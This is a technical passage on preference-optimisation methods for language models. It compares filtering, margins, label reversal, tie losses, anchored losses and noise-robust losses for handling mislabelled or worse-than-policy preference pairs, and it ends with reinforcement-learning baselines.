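
Morimura and colleagues say this ratio tends to exceed 1 as training progresses, which makes the chosen response the more sensitive of the two. They checked the assumptions about gradients on 120 pairs of GPT-2 Large responses to a single prompt, and the assumptions largely held.

For wrong-direction pairs, the calculation often gives the opposite result, because the policy may assign its own rejected draft a far higher probability than a chosen response from another source. In the earlier DPO example, the log-probabilities started at −120 for the 7-point alternative and −110 for the 8-point draft. The ratio is $e^{-10}$, so the draft loses about 22,000 times as much probability as the alternative gains.

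The diversity argument is also weaker than it sounds. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs of refusals made refusals in general less likely, so training against one good answer also made other good answers less likely. Pan and colleagues did find that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than that of the rejected one, but in their pairs the chosen response was the better of the two. There is a good case for filtering out poor chosen responses, but it doesn't show that good rejected responses can be ignored. Morimura and colleagues themselves list the treatment of rejected responses as future work.

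### What the filter throws away

Morimura and colleagues report that the number of remaining pairs decays exponentially. Their training runs give a rough estimate of the rate. On the Anthropic data, fDPO ran for eight epochs and DPO for four, but fDPO took fewer steps in total, so its average epoch used less than half of the pairs. If the filter removed a constant share of the remaining pairs each time, at most about a quarter were left by the eighth epoch. Training on fewer pairs also saved more time than the extra sampling took, and a run lasted about 2.5 days with fDPO and 2.8 with DPO.

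A filter like this removes most of the data even if the policy never improves. Suppose the policy's responses have the same distribution of scores as the chosen responses, and training doesn't change the policy. After $m$ rounds of filtering, a chosen response has faced $m$ new responses, and it survives only if it scored highest of all $m+1$. Each of them is equally likely to score highest, so the share of pairs that survives is

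$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

Half the pairs are left after one round, a fifth after four and a ninth after eight. Over eight epochs, the policy trains on only 1.8 epochs' worth of data.

If the reward model were perfect, this would be a fairly good way to select data. Each survivor after eight rounds would be the best of nine responses, about 1.49 standard deviations above average. With an imperfect reward model, responses survive partly because they are good and partly because they are overrated. If the model's errors vary as much as true quality does, the survivors' true quality averages 1.05 standard deviations above the mean, but their scores exceed their true quality by another 1.05.

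The overrating persists because a chosen response keeps the same score in every round. Morimura and colleagues found that their filter's precision (the share of deleted pairs that should have been deleted) stayed steady over the epochs, but its recall (the share of bad pairs that it deleted) fell. They attribute the fall to chosen responses that the reward model consistently overrates, which make up a growing share of the remaining data.

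Training the reward model on the same pairs it later filters may make this worse, because the model has learned to score those chosen responses highly. Smaller reward models may have worked better in the experiments partly because they memorise less, but this explanation was not tested.

Comparing each chosen response with the policy's average score over many samples would avoid the steady loss of pairs. If the policy stayed fixed, the filter would keep about half the pairs, and nearly the same ones every round. The closest thing Morimura and colleagues tried was making the policy's sampling less random during filtering. This didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse, so using the average may not help in practice either.

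Permanently deleting pairs also assumes that the policy will retain what it learned from them. Some evidence against this comes from Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which trains in rounds and mixes some pairs from earlier rounds into each new one. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented DNO and found that removing the old pairs lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers) by 9.9 points. They suggest that the model may return to behaviours that earlier training had penalised, but the result comes from a single run and they did not examine those behaviours.

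### Requiring a margin

A margin filter guards against noisy scores by accepting a candidate only if it scores at least some margin $\tau$ higher than the current response. Raising $\tau$ lets fewer false improvements through but also rejects more real ones.

The earlier noise model, in which each candidate is one unit better or one unit worse than the current response, shows how steep the tradeoff is. The last two columns give the share of accepted candidates that are worse than the current response.

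| Margin $\tau$ | Better candidates accepted | Worse candidates accepted | Worse among accepted, if half of all are worse | Worse among accepted, if 90% are worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 24% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 14% | 59% |
| 2 | 24% | 2% | 7% | 39% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.2% | 3% | 21% |

When half the candidates are worse than the current response, a margin of 1 is a reasonable trade-off, because it removes two-thirds of the false improvements and a third of the real ones. When 90% are worse, even a margin of 3 rejects 92% of the real improvements, and one in five of the candidates it accepts is still worse than the current response. A margin that worked at the start of training can therefore be too low later.

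Margins also help against the winner's curse. When all eight candidates are one unit worse than the current response, a margin of 1 cuts the chance that one of them wins from 64% to 31%, and a margin of 2 cuts it to 9%. A margin gives much less protection against errors that the candidates share, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on only the 42,000 pairs whose chosen response scored at least 1 point higher than the rejected one on a 10-point scale. After one epoch each, the filtered run had a win rate of 11.60% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the unfiltered run 9.60%, although the filtered run used a third less data and took fewer steps.

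The result is only weak evidence for filtering. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and if each counted as a win or loss, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. The filtering also compared the two stored responses with each other, so it removed doubtful labels but didn't check whether the model being trained could already do better than either response.

Tsai and colleagues varied the margin from 1 to 5 points on a 0–6 scale, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GPT-4o as the judge. The number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, with the best result at a margin of 3. They didn't train on unfiltered pairs, so the experiment can't show whether using a margin helps.

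The quality of the chosen responses probably explains part of this flat result. A response had to score at least 5 to be chosen, a rule that follows Rosset and colleagues. The average chosen response therefore stayed between 5.8 and 6.0 at every margin, while the average rejected response fell from 3.7 to 0.9. Raising the margin mostly selected worse rejected responses, which Pan and colleagues' results suggest should matter little.

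Other pipelines also combine a margin with a minimum quality. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires a clear difference in safety between the two responses and discards pairs whose preferred response is unsafe. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to read text from images, discards pairs in which both responses score below 800. A fixed minimum screens out bad chosen responses but does not depend on how good the policy is. A minimum of 5 would keep the 7-point summary whether the policy's summaries usually scored 4 or 9.

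Morimura and colleagues tested a margin that works in the opposite direction. They deleted a pair only if the policy's response beat the chosen one by more than $\epsilon$, so a larger margin kept more data. As the margin grew, the filter's precision rose and its recall fell, as expected, but the trained policy generally got worse. The best setting was no margin, so in that experiment keeping poor pairs did more damage than losing good ones.

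### Skipping the pair or reversing it

When the judge rates the current response as better, the pipeline can either leave the pair out or store it with the current response marked as chosen. Rosset and colleagues compared these two options. In each round, the policy wrote five responses to a prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo, the "teacher", wrote a sixth and scored all six. Tsai and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-4o.

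| Rule | Rosset: raw win rate | Rosset: length-controlled | Tsai: raw win rate | Tsai: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher always chosen | 16.1 | 16.2 | 42.0 | 35.2 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 19.2 | 21.6 | 38.6 | 38.0 |
| Any clear winner chosen | 25.0 | 22.6 | 41.8 | 43.9 |

(The two studies used different models and opponents, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

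On the length-controlled measure, leaving out the pairs that the teacher lost worked better than assuming the teacher is always better, and letting the policy's responses win worked better still. Most of the gain in Rosset and colleagues' results came from leaving pairs out, while most of it in Tsai and colleagues' came from letting the policy win. In Tsai and colleagues' raw win rates, leaving pairs out did worse than assuming the teacher is always better.

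The last rule also had advantages unrelated to reversed pairs. It allowed comparisons between two of the policy's own responses, so it produced many more pairs and more updates. In Tsai and colleagues' study, it produced the longest answers, so its advantage depends on the length correction. Answers averaged 5,324 characters under this rule, 4,802 with only the pairs that the teacher won, and 3,207 when the teacher was always chosen. Each of the study's figures comes from one run, with GPT-4o as teacher, judge and opponent.

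Skipping leaves less data to train on as the policy improves, as both studies show. In Rosset and colleagues' restricted runs, the number of new pairs fell from 42,400 in the first round to 9,900 in the third. Pairing the policy's own samples with one another can make up for some of this loss. When Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher's responses, the trained model still scored 5.3 points above the untrained one, though 6.9 points below the full method.

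Both studies also lowered the margin for some of the policy's wins. Tsai and colleagues normally required a margin of two points but accepted one point when the policy beat the teacher, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. Rosset and colleagues accepted one point for any pair that one of the policy's responses won, because the teacher's answers rarely scored below 5. It is unknown whether one point is the right margin for these wins. A margin that is too high still discards real wins by the policy, and one that is too low creates wrong-direction pairs in the policy's favour.

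### Filters that use the policy's own probabilities

Sampling and scoring a new response for every pair is expensive, so several recent filters use probabilities that the model computes for the stored responses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, rank pairs by "alignment potential":

$$M_{AP} = |\Delta r| - |\Delta \hat r_\theta|$$

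Here $\Delta r$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and $\Delta \hat r_\theta$ is the same difference in the policy's implicit rewards. A pair ranks high if $\Delta r$ is large and the policy hasn't learned that difference yet.

The absolute value in the second term protects against wrong labels. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute value, the policy's gap would count as −5.5 and the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the filter would select it as especially valuable. With the absolute value, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

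The same protection removes the pairs most worth learning from, those in which the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 recheck the top 10% of pairs under each version, and its judgments matched the labels notably more often when the formula used the absolute value. On their data, strong disagreement was more often a sign of a labelling error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it also did better when trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential than on 40% picked at random or by either gap alone.

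This filter can't help in the first round of ordinary DPO, because every implicit reward starts at zero and the formula reduces to the reward model's margin. The problem doesn't arise with SimPO, a variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues also used, because its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs using the implicit gap, so the choice of reference model matters there too.

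*P²-DPO* (2026) uses the reference model's log-probabilities to calculate how much more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one, and keeps the central 95% of its 5,733 self-generated pairs. This removes some pairs that the model strongly ranks against their label, but at most a few percent of the data. If one pair in six had the wrong order, as when a pipeline always prefers the best of five new samples to the draft, most of the errors would remain.

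A response can be good even if the model gives it a low probability, since a doctor's correction may contain information the model lacks. *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2025) filters prompts by outcome instead of probability, dropping those that the current policy always gets right or always gets wrong.

### Filtering for stronger models

Filtering should become more useful as the policy improves, because more of the assumed labels will be wrong. This can happen quickly. In Rosset and colleagues' Direct Nash Optimization, the policy won 12% of its clear-cut comparisons with the teacher in the first round and 82% in the third. For Tsai and colleagues' Llama model, the share rose from 9% to 56%. Policy wins counted at a lower margin than teacher wins, which inflates these shares, but this was true in every round, so it can't easily explain the rise.

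It is less clear whether filters work well on strong models. The policies in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, and those in the fDPO tests had at most 2.8 billion. In most of the experiments, the judge or teacher was also much stronger than the policy. A developer training a leading model has no such judge, and the remaining comparisons are between responses of similar quality, where judges are least accurate.

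## Changing the loss so that a worse alternative does less harm

A pipeline can keep a pair whose alternative is worse and change how the loss handles it, instead of filtering the pair out. It can swap the two labels, declare a tie, control the probability of each response separately, or use a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Each option requires different knowledge about the pair.

### Reversing the label

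When a judge rates the draft above the best alternative, the pipeline can store the draft as chosen. Let $m$ still be the implicit reward of the alternative minus that of the draft. Swapping the labels changes its sign, so the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}} = -\log \sigma(-m)$$

The pipeline only has to know which response is better, so the new label is right whenever the judge is.

A model can still learn very little from a correct label. When the draft is worth 8, the alternative is worth 7 and the policy averages 6, the first-order formula for expected utility gives $2\,p_{\text{draft}} - p_{\text{alt}}$. If a person or another model wrote the alternative, $p_{\text{alt}}$ is close to zero, so nearly all of the effect comes from making the model's own draft more probable.

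Reversal helps if the pipeline reinforces the model's better drafts and leaves out its worse ones. But if the alternatives are so weak that every draft beats them, the chosen responses are just random samples from the model, and equally weighted updates toward them cancel out on average. The model therefore learns least from reversal on the prompts it handles best, where its drafts nearly always win.

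A correctly reversed pair can still do harm. If the policy's drafts average a score of 6, reinforcing a draft that scores 5 makes the policy worse, even if the alternative scores only 4. Reversal also makes the rejected text one that the policy would rarely write. Lowering the probability of such a text causes squeezing, which over many rounds would probably make the model's writing less varied.

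Some methods make the opposite assumption, that the model's own response may be a bad habit. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a penalty on the response the reference model writes when it always picks the most probable next token. If that response is already the best answer available, the penalty would do much the same damage as a wrong-direction pair.

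### Treating the pair as a tie

Declaring a tie requires only that the two responses are about equally good, which suits a judge that can't tell a 7 from an 8. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for ties, so Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced it with two older statistical models that do. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that judges notice a difference only when it exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

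$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m - \alpha)\,\sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m} + 2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-m/2}}{1 + e^{-m} + 2\nu e^{-m/2}}$$

Here "win" means the first response of the pair wins. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so two equal responses tie half the time. The loss is $-\log P(\text{win})$ for a clear pair and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ for a tied one.

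The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where every pair starts, so a tied pair has no effect until training on other pairs moves its margin. At a margin of 2 in either direction, the Rao–Kupper loss pushes the margin back toward zero with a weight of 0.67 and the Davidson loss with a weight of 0.23.

Treating a pair as a tie differs from skipping it, because when a pair is skipped, training on other pairs can still make the model strongly favor one of the two responses. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in BLOOMZ-mt, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. For each sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric. They paired the best and worst translations as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie.

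After DPO training on clear pairs alone (with $\beta = 0.1$), the margins on new tied pairs had a mean of only 0.7 but a standard deviation of 13.2. The model strongly preferred one of two equally good translations, and the direction of the preference varied from pair to pair. Adding tied pairs to the training data and using the Rao–Kupper loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3.

The model also became better at recognising ties. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new tied pairs. Training with the tie loss raised accuracy on tied pairs to 72% but lowered it on clear pairs to 75%.

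When Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to ordinary DPO, marking the slightly better response as chosen, performance dropped in both translation tests and in a summarization test. The tie losses avoided that drop and kept the models closer to the reference policy, which is useful to a developer who wants to limit side effects. But the models translated and summarized only about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone.

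All of these ties were between responses of similar quality. An alternative that fails to beat the draft may be much worse, like the 3-point summary, and treating that pair as a tie would undo any correct preference the policy had learned. The harm is limited because the tie loss stops pushing the margin once it reaches zero, while a pair labeled in the wrong direction keeps pushing it past zero.

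Using Rao–Kupper to model ties also raises the initial weight of a pair labelled as a win, from 0.5 in DPO to 0.75. A wrong-direction pair that the judge fails to mark as a tie therefore does more damage at first than it would in ordinary DPO.

### Anchoring each response separately

A pair can be in the right order and still have a chosen response that is worse than what the policy usually writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed anchored preference optimization (APO) for this case. DPO controls only the difference between the two implicit rewards, while APO also specifies which way each response's probability should move. It has two main versions:

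$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. APO-zero raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, and lowers the rejected one more.

The gradients show how this works. Let $\delta(t) = \sigma(t)\,(1 - \sigma(t))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $t = 0$. A training step pushes each log-probability with these weights, times $\beta$:

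| Loss | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | $+\delta(\hat r_w)$ | $-\delta(\hat r_l)$ |
| APO-down | $\delta(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) - \delta(\hat r_w)$ | $-\delta(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$ |

Both implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so APO-zero's first step has the same direction as DPO's and half the size. APO-down's first step has a weight of zero on the chosen response and −0.25 on the rejected one. After the rejected response's implicit reward has fallen to −1, the weights are −0.05 on the chosen response and −0.20 on the rejected one, so both lose probability.

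The three-response example shows why this can help. With DPO, the gain from the correct pair "B over C" had vanished by a log-weight change of 0.5, because B is below the policy's average. Lowering C by 0.5 and B by 0.1 instead raises expected utility from 0.83 to 0.86. (Filtered DPO would tend to delete this pair, and would lose the information that C is bad.)

To choose a version of APO, a developer has to know whether the chosen response is better or worse than the policy's usual output. The pair must also be in the right order. On "7 over 8", APO-down's first step only lowers the good draft's probability. This is slightly milder than DPO's step if the alternative is below the policy's average, but it still makes the policy worse. The pipeline has to reverse the pair first, and APO-zero is then the better version because the draft is above average.

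### What the APO experiments found

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The first used UltraFeedback's existing answers, most of which came from weaker models. The second used pairs of Llama's own answers, with GPT4-turbo choosing the winner. The third used GPT4-turbo's revisions of Llama's answers, a method they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The fourth was called "Stronger Preferred".

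Each run lasted 18 epochs, with the model tested after every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change in score, averaged over the 18 checkpoints, for the June and August 2024 versions of the benchmark, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Chosen responses | Version | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weaker than Llama | June | −0.74 (1.15) | −1.99 (1.23) | +0.64 (0.98) |
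| Mostly weaker than Llama | August | +2.85 (0.75) | +1.26 (1.62) | +3.52 (0.85) |
| Llama's own samples | June | +0.56 (1.61) | +0.02 (1.66) | +1.60 (0.95) |
| Llama's own samples | August | +2.71 (1.41) | +2.19 (1.28) | +3.06 (0.76) |
| GPT4-turbo revisions | June | −1.68 (1.73) | +2.93 (1.98) | −5.22 (1.55) |
| GPT4-turbo revisions | August | +2.77 (1.40) | +4.39 (0.89) | −3.61 (1.05) |

For revisions, APO-zero beat APO-down by about 8 points on both versions, a gap many times the spread between checkpoints. Lowering the probability of chosen responses that are better than the model's own is therefore a serious mistake.

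The results are less certain in the opposite case, where the chosen responses are weaker. APO-down beat DPO by 1.4 points in June and 0.7 in August, which is about the size of the spread. The checkpoints also come from a single training run, so the standard deviations don't measure variation between runs. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, DPO gained slightly more than APO-down on this dataset (2.94 against 2.40).

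The other methods tested provide some extra support. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and a paired version of KTO (another preference method) both raise the probability of the chosen response, as APO-zero does. On the weaker data, all three did worse than DPO, and DPO did worse than APO-down, on both versions of the benchmark. The direction of the effect therefore looks real, though its size is unclear.

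D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that APO-zero is best for Llama's own judged samples, because its best checkpoint scored highest. But APO-down had the higher average score across all checkpoints on both versions. A developer who can't test every checkpoint on a reliable benchmark should probably compare the methods by their average scores.

Strong chosen responses did not guarantee improvement. GPT4-turbo also wrote the chosen answers in "Stronger Preferred", but in the June test, training on that dataset lowered the score by 6.94 points with DPO and 12.51 with APO-down. The best CLAIR checkpoint gained 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT4-turbo. CLAIR's chosen and rejected answers shared 43% of their tokens (the overlap divided by the union), compared with 24% for "Stronger Preferred". D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the loss trains the model on any difference between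 the two responses, so a small revision leaves fewer irrelevant differences to learn. By the same argument, a small revision that makes a draft worse would teach the model that specific fault very efficiently.

All of these experiments chose one version of APO for a whole dataset. On UltraFeedback's existing answers, APO-down therefore also lowers the probability of winning answers that are better than Llama's own. The obvious next step, which no published method appears to take, is to choose a version for each pair by comparing the winning answer's score with the average score of a few new samples from the policy.

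The closest is UAPO, from Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*. It learns an anchor $r_\perp$ for each prompt and places it between the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UAPO}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_\perp) - \log \sigma(r_\perp - r_l)$$

UAPO adapts the anchor to each prompt, but its loss always pushes the chosen response above that anchor, even when the response is weak.

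### Losses built for random label errors

The remaining approach keeps the labels as they are and uses a loss that tolerates some errors in them. It doesn't require identifying the mislabelled pairs, though some versions require the overall error rate $\varepsilon$. Here $m$ is again the margin of the response labelled chosen over the one labelled rejected.

Label smoothing, known in this setting as conservative DPO or cDPO, treats every label as if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

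$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1 - \varepsilon)\log \sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m)$$

On a single pair, the loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.22$, training stops at a margin of 1.27 instead of pushing the two responses apart indefinitely. This limits the benefit from a correct label as much as the damage from a wrong one.

Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the error's expected effect:

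$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1 - \varepsilon)\log \sigma(m) + \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, write $\ell(m)$ for the DPO loss and average over the two possible labels. The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and what is left is

$$\frac{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1 - 2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$$

So with the right $\varepsilon$, the loss on noisy data equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean data. But dividing by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ makes individual updates larger and therefore noisier.

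Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, avoid having to know the error rate. Their loss gives less weight to a pair when the policy strongly disagrees with its label:

$$w_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1 + \alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[1 + \alpha\,\sigma(m)\big]$$

This $\alpha$ controls how conservative the loss is and is unrelated to the tie threshold. At the usual $\alpha = 14$, ROPO's weight is about 1 at a margin of zero, 0.59 when the policy favors the rejected response by 2, and 0.27 when it does so by 5. DPO's weights at those margins are 0.5, 0.88 and 0.99, so DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that ROPO discounts.

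The full ROPO method also deletes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. On a summarization dataset with added label errors, 60% of the pairs ROPO would delete had flipped labels, compared with about 34% if it ranked pairs by DPO's loss instead.

Liang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random and compared the methods. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the win rates against an older OpenAI model were:

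| Method | No added errors | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 |
| ROPO, robust loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO, full method | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The robust loss accounts for most of ROPO's advantage at 40% added errors, and cDPO did much worse than ordinary DPO. DPO's 90.6 comes from another team's published model, so the scores in the first column aren't directly comparable. On summaries, the full ROPO method scored 79.0 against DPO's 63.0 even with no added errors. Liang and colleagues attribute this gap to errors already in the data, but ROPO also generates new pairs, which may explain some of it.

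The new pairs that ROPO adds are a concern when the policy is strong. For each deleted pair, ROPO samples several new responses from the model, labels the original responses as better than the samples, and adds the pair with the lowest loss. Labels assigned this way go wrong when the policy improves, and ROPO applies them to prompts whose labels were already in doubt. Choosing the pair with the lowest loss helps somewhat, because the policy's implicit reward already tends to agree with that pair's label.

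### When the errors cluster

These tests flipped labels at random, but assigned labels are wrong mostly on prompts that the model handles well. In the earlier example with two groups of prompts, the overall error rate was 22%, so a developer who measured only that rate would set $\varepsilon = 0.22$.

If the policy can learn a separate margin for each group of prompts, we can work out the margins it would settle at under each loss after long training. A positive margin favours the truly better response.

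| Loss | Prompts handled poorly (5% wrong) | Prompts handled well (90% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2.9 | −2.2 |
| cDPO | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| rDPO | rises without limit | falls without limit |
| ROPO loss, $\alpha = 14$ | +5.6 | −4.8 |

None of the losses recovers the right order on the prompts that the model handles well, and two of them make the problem worse. Liang and colleagues prove that the robust part of their loss has the same optimum with or without noise, provided that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. That optimum follows the majority of labels, and on these prompts the majority is wrong. Label smoothing does the least damage here, although it did worst in the random-noise tests.

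The rDPO formula would work if the developer knew the error rate of each group. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the divisor $1 - 2\varepsilon$ is negative, and the loss becomes $1.125\,\ell(-m) - 0.125\,\ell(m)$, which in effect reverses the labels. Estimating a group's error rate requires judging only a sample of its pairs, which could take less work than judging every pair. The developer would still have to find the groups and repeat the estimate as the policy improves.

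The calculation assumes that the policy learns the two groups separately. If it can't tell them apart, it learns the right order for both, because 78% of the labels are correct. Real models probably fall in between, since a preference for accurate answers, for example, could carry over from one topic to another.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a setting in which correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. Their theory covers DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps. It assumes that the model represents examples as two clusters of directions, each with its own correct preference, and that errors flip labels at random. When the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly until the error rate $\varepsilon$ gets close to one half. The number of training pairs needed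 grows at least as fast as $1/(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2$, so going from 20% errors to 40% takes about nine times as much data.

The paper's experiments with Llama models are consistent with this. The models learned to accept or reject statements about a particular behaviour, and accuracy held up longer under random label flips when the two kinds of statement were further apart in the model's internal representation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated them better than the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and was more robust to the flips.

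Im and Li remark that if each example has its own error rate, the theorem should apply with the average rate, because the proof controls how many labels are wrong. That seems right when the rates are unrelated to the content of the examples, but clustered errors can dominate one region of the data without changing the average. Im and Li also expect a higher risk when the errors fall in the worst possible places. They leave the analysis of noise-robust losses to future work.

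Even random errors can damage a strong model if the data rarely covers its best responses. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) constructs a case with three responses where the initial policy is already the best available. The best response appears rarely in the data, and by bad luck its few labels mark it as rejected. The paper proves that the trained policy's expected reward then drops by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. The result holds for DPO at every value of $\beta$, so a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't prevent the drop.

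Their remedy changes the labels gradually during training so that the gradients of untrustworthy pairs shrink. Together with a second change to the loss, this improved on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but that figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. The method addresses chance errors in sparse data. A pipeline that always rejects the model's draft produces many labels that agree with one another, so the method may not detect the wrong ones.

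### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

If the current response is in the rejected slot, the reference model will often consider it more probable than the alternative. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call such pairs "pessimistic" and argue that DPO gives up on them too early. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. DPO's margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so it can be large even while the policy still finds the rejected response more probable. Their method, HyPO, replaces the margin with

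$$\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\}\big)$$

In the earlier example of DPO training on the two summaries, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -10$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO gives this pair a starting weight of 0.5, and HyPO gives it 0.73. At the later log-probabilities in that example, the weights are 0.18 and 0.38. HyPO's larger weight throughout training would help if the label were correct, but it does harm here because the label is incorrect.

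HyPO's stronger pull helped on UltraFeedback, where a judge supplied the labels. Yuan and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss, and the HyPO version beat the DPO version in 55.9% of direct comparisons. The larger gains in their main results also depend on a better reference model and an extra margin. In their ablation, HyPO kept about half of its advantage over DPO without these two additions.

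Pessimistic pairs are common, though their labels aren't necessarily wrong. They made up about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs even when the reference model had already gone through preference training.

ROPO reduces the weight of a pair when the policy disagrees with its label, while HyPO increases the weight when the reference model disagrees. ROPO measures disagreement by how the probabilities have changed during training, and HyPO by the probabilities themselves. ROPO also allows for wrong labels, whereas HyPO assumes that labels are generally reliable. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and that HyPO may amplify noise when the reference model is right and the label is wrong. HyPO would therefore be a poor choice for a pipeline that marks every edit as an improvement, especially with a strong policy.

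## Scoring alternatives against the current response in reinforcement learning

All of these losses start from a pair, so the pipeline has to know or assume which response is better. Reinforcement learning works without pairs. The policy samples a response $y$, a judge gives it a reward $R(x,y)$, and the trainer subtracts a reference value $b$, the *baseline*. The difference is the *advantage*, which sets the sign and size of the update:

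$$g = \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A positive advantage makes a sampled response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If the baseline is the current response's reward, any sample that scores lower gets a negative advantage, and no step of the pipeline has to select a preferred response.

The choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which response the policy happens to sample. The proof takes one line:

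$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline changes how noisy the updates are. Without one, the updates push up the probability of every response with a positive reward, and the policy improves only because they push up the better ones more.

### The greedy response as the baseline

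Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used the model's greedy caption as the baseline, which is the caption it writes by always picking the most probable next word. They also generated captions this way after training. Training makes captions that score higher than the greedy one more probable and those that score lower less probable.

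A captioning model scored 90.9 on CIDEr, a metric that compares captions with human-written ones, after ordinary supervised training and 106.3 after self-critical training. MIXER, an earlier reinforcement learning method, reached 104.9. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the metric, and the self-critical baseline added little.

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same baseline to language models trained with a reward model. The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict rewards. ReMax replaces that network with one extra greedy response per prompt, which saves about half the memory. In the paper's tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, training without any baseline did not raise the reward.

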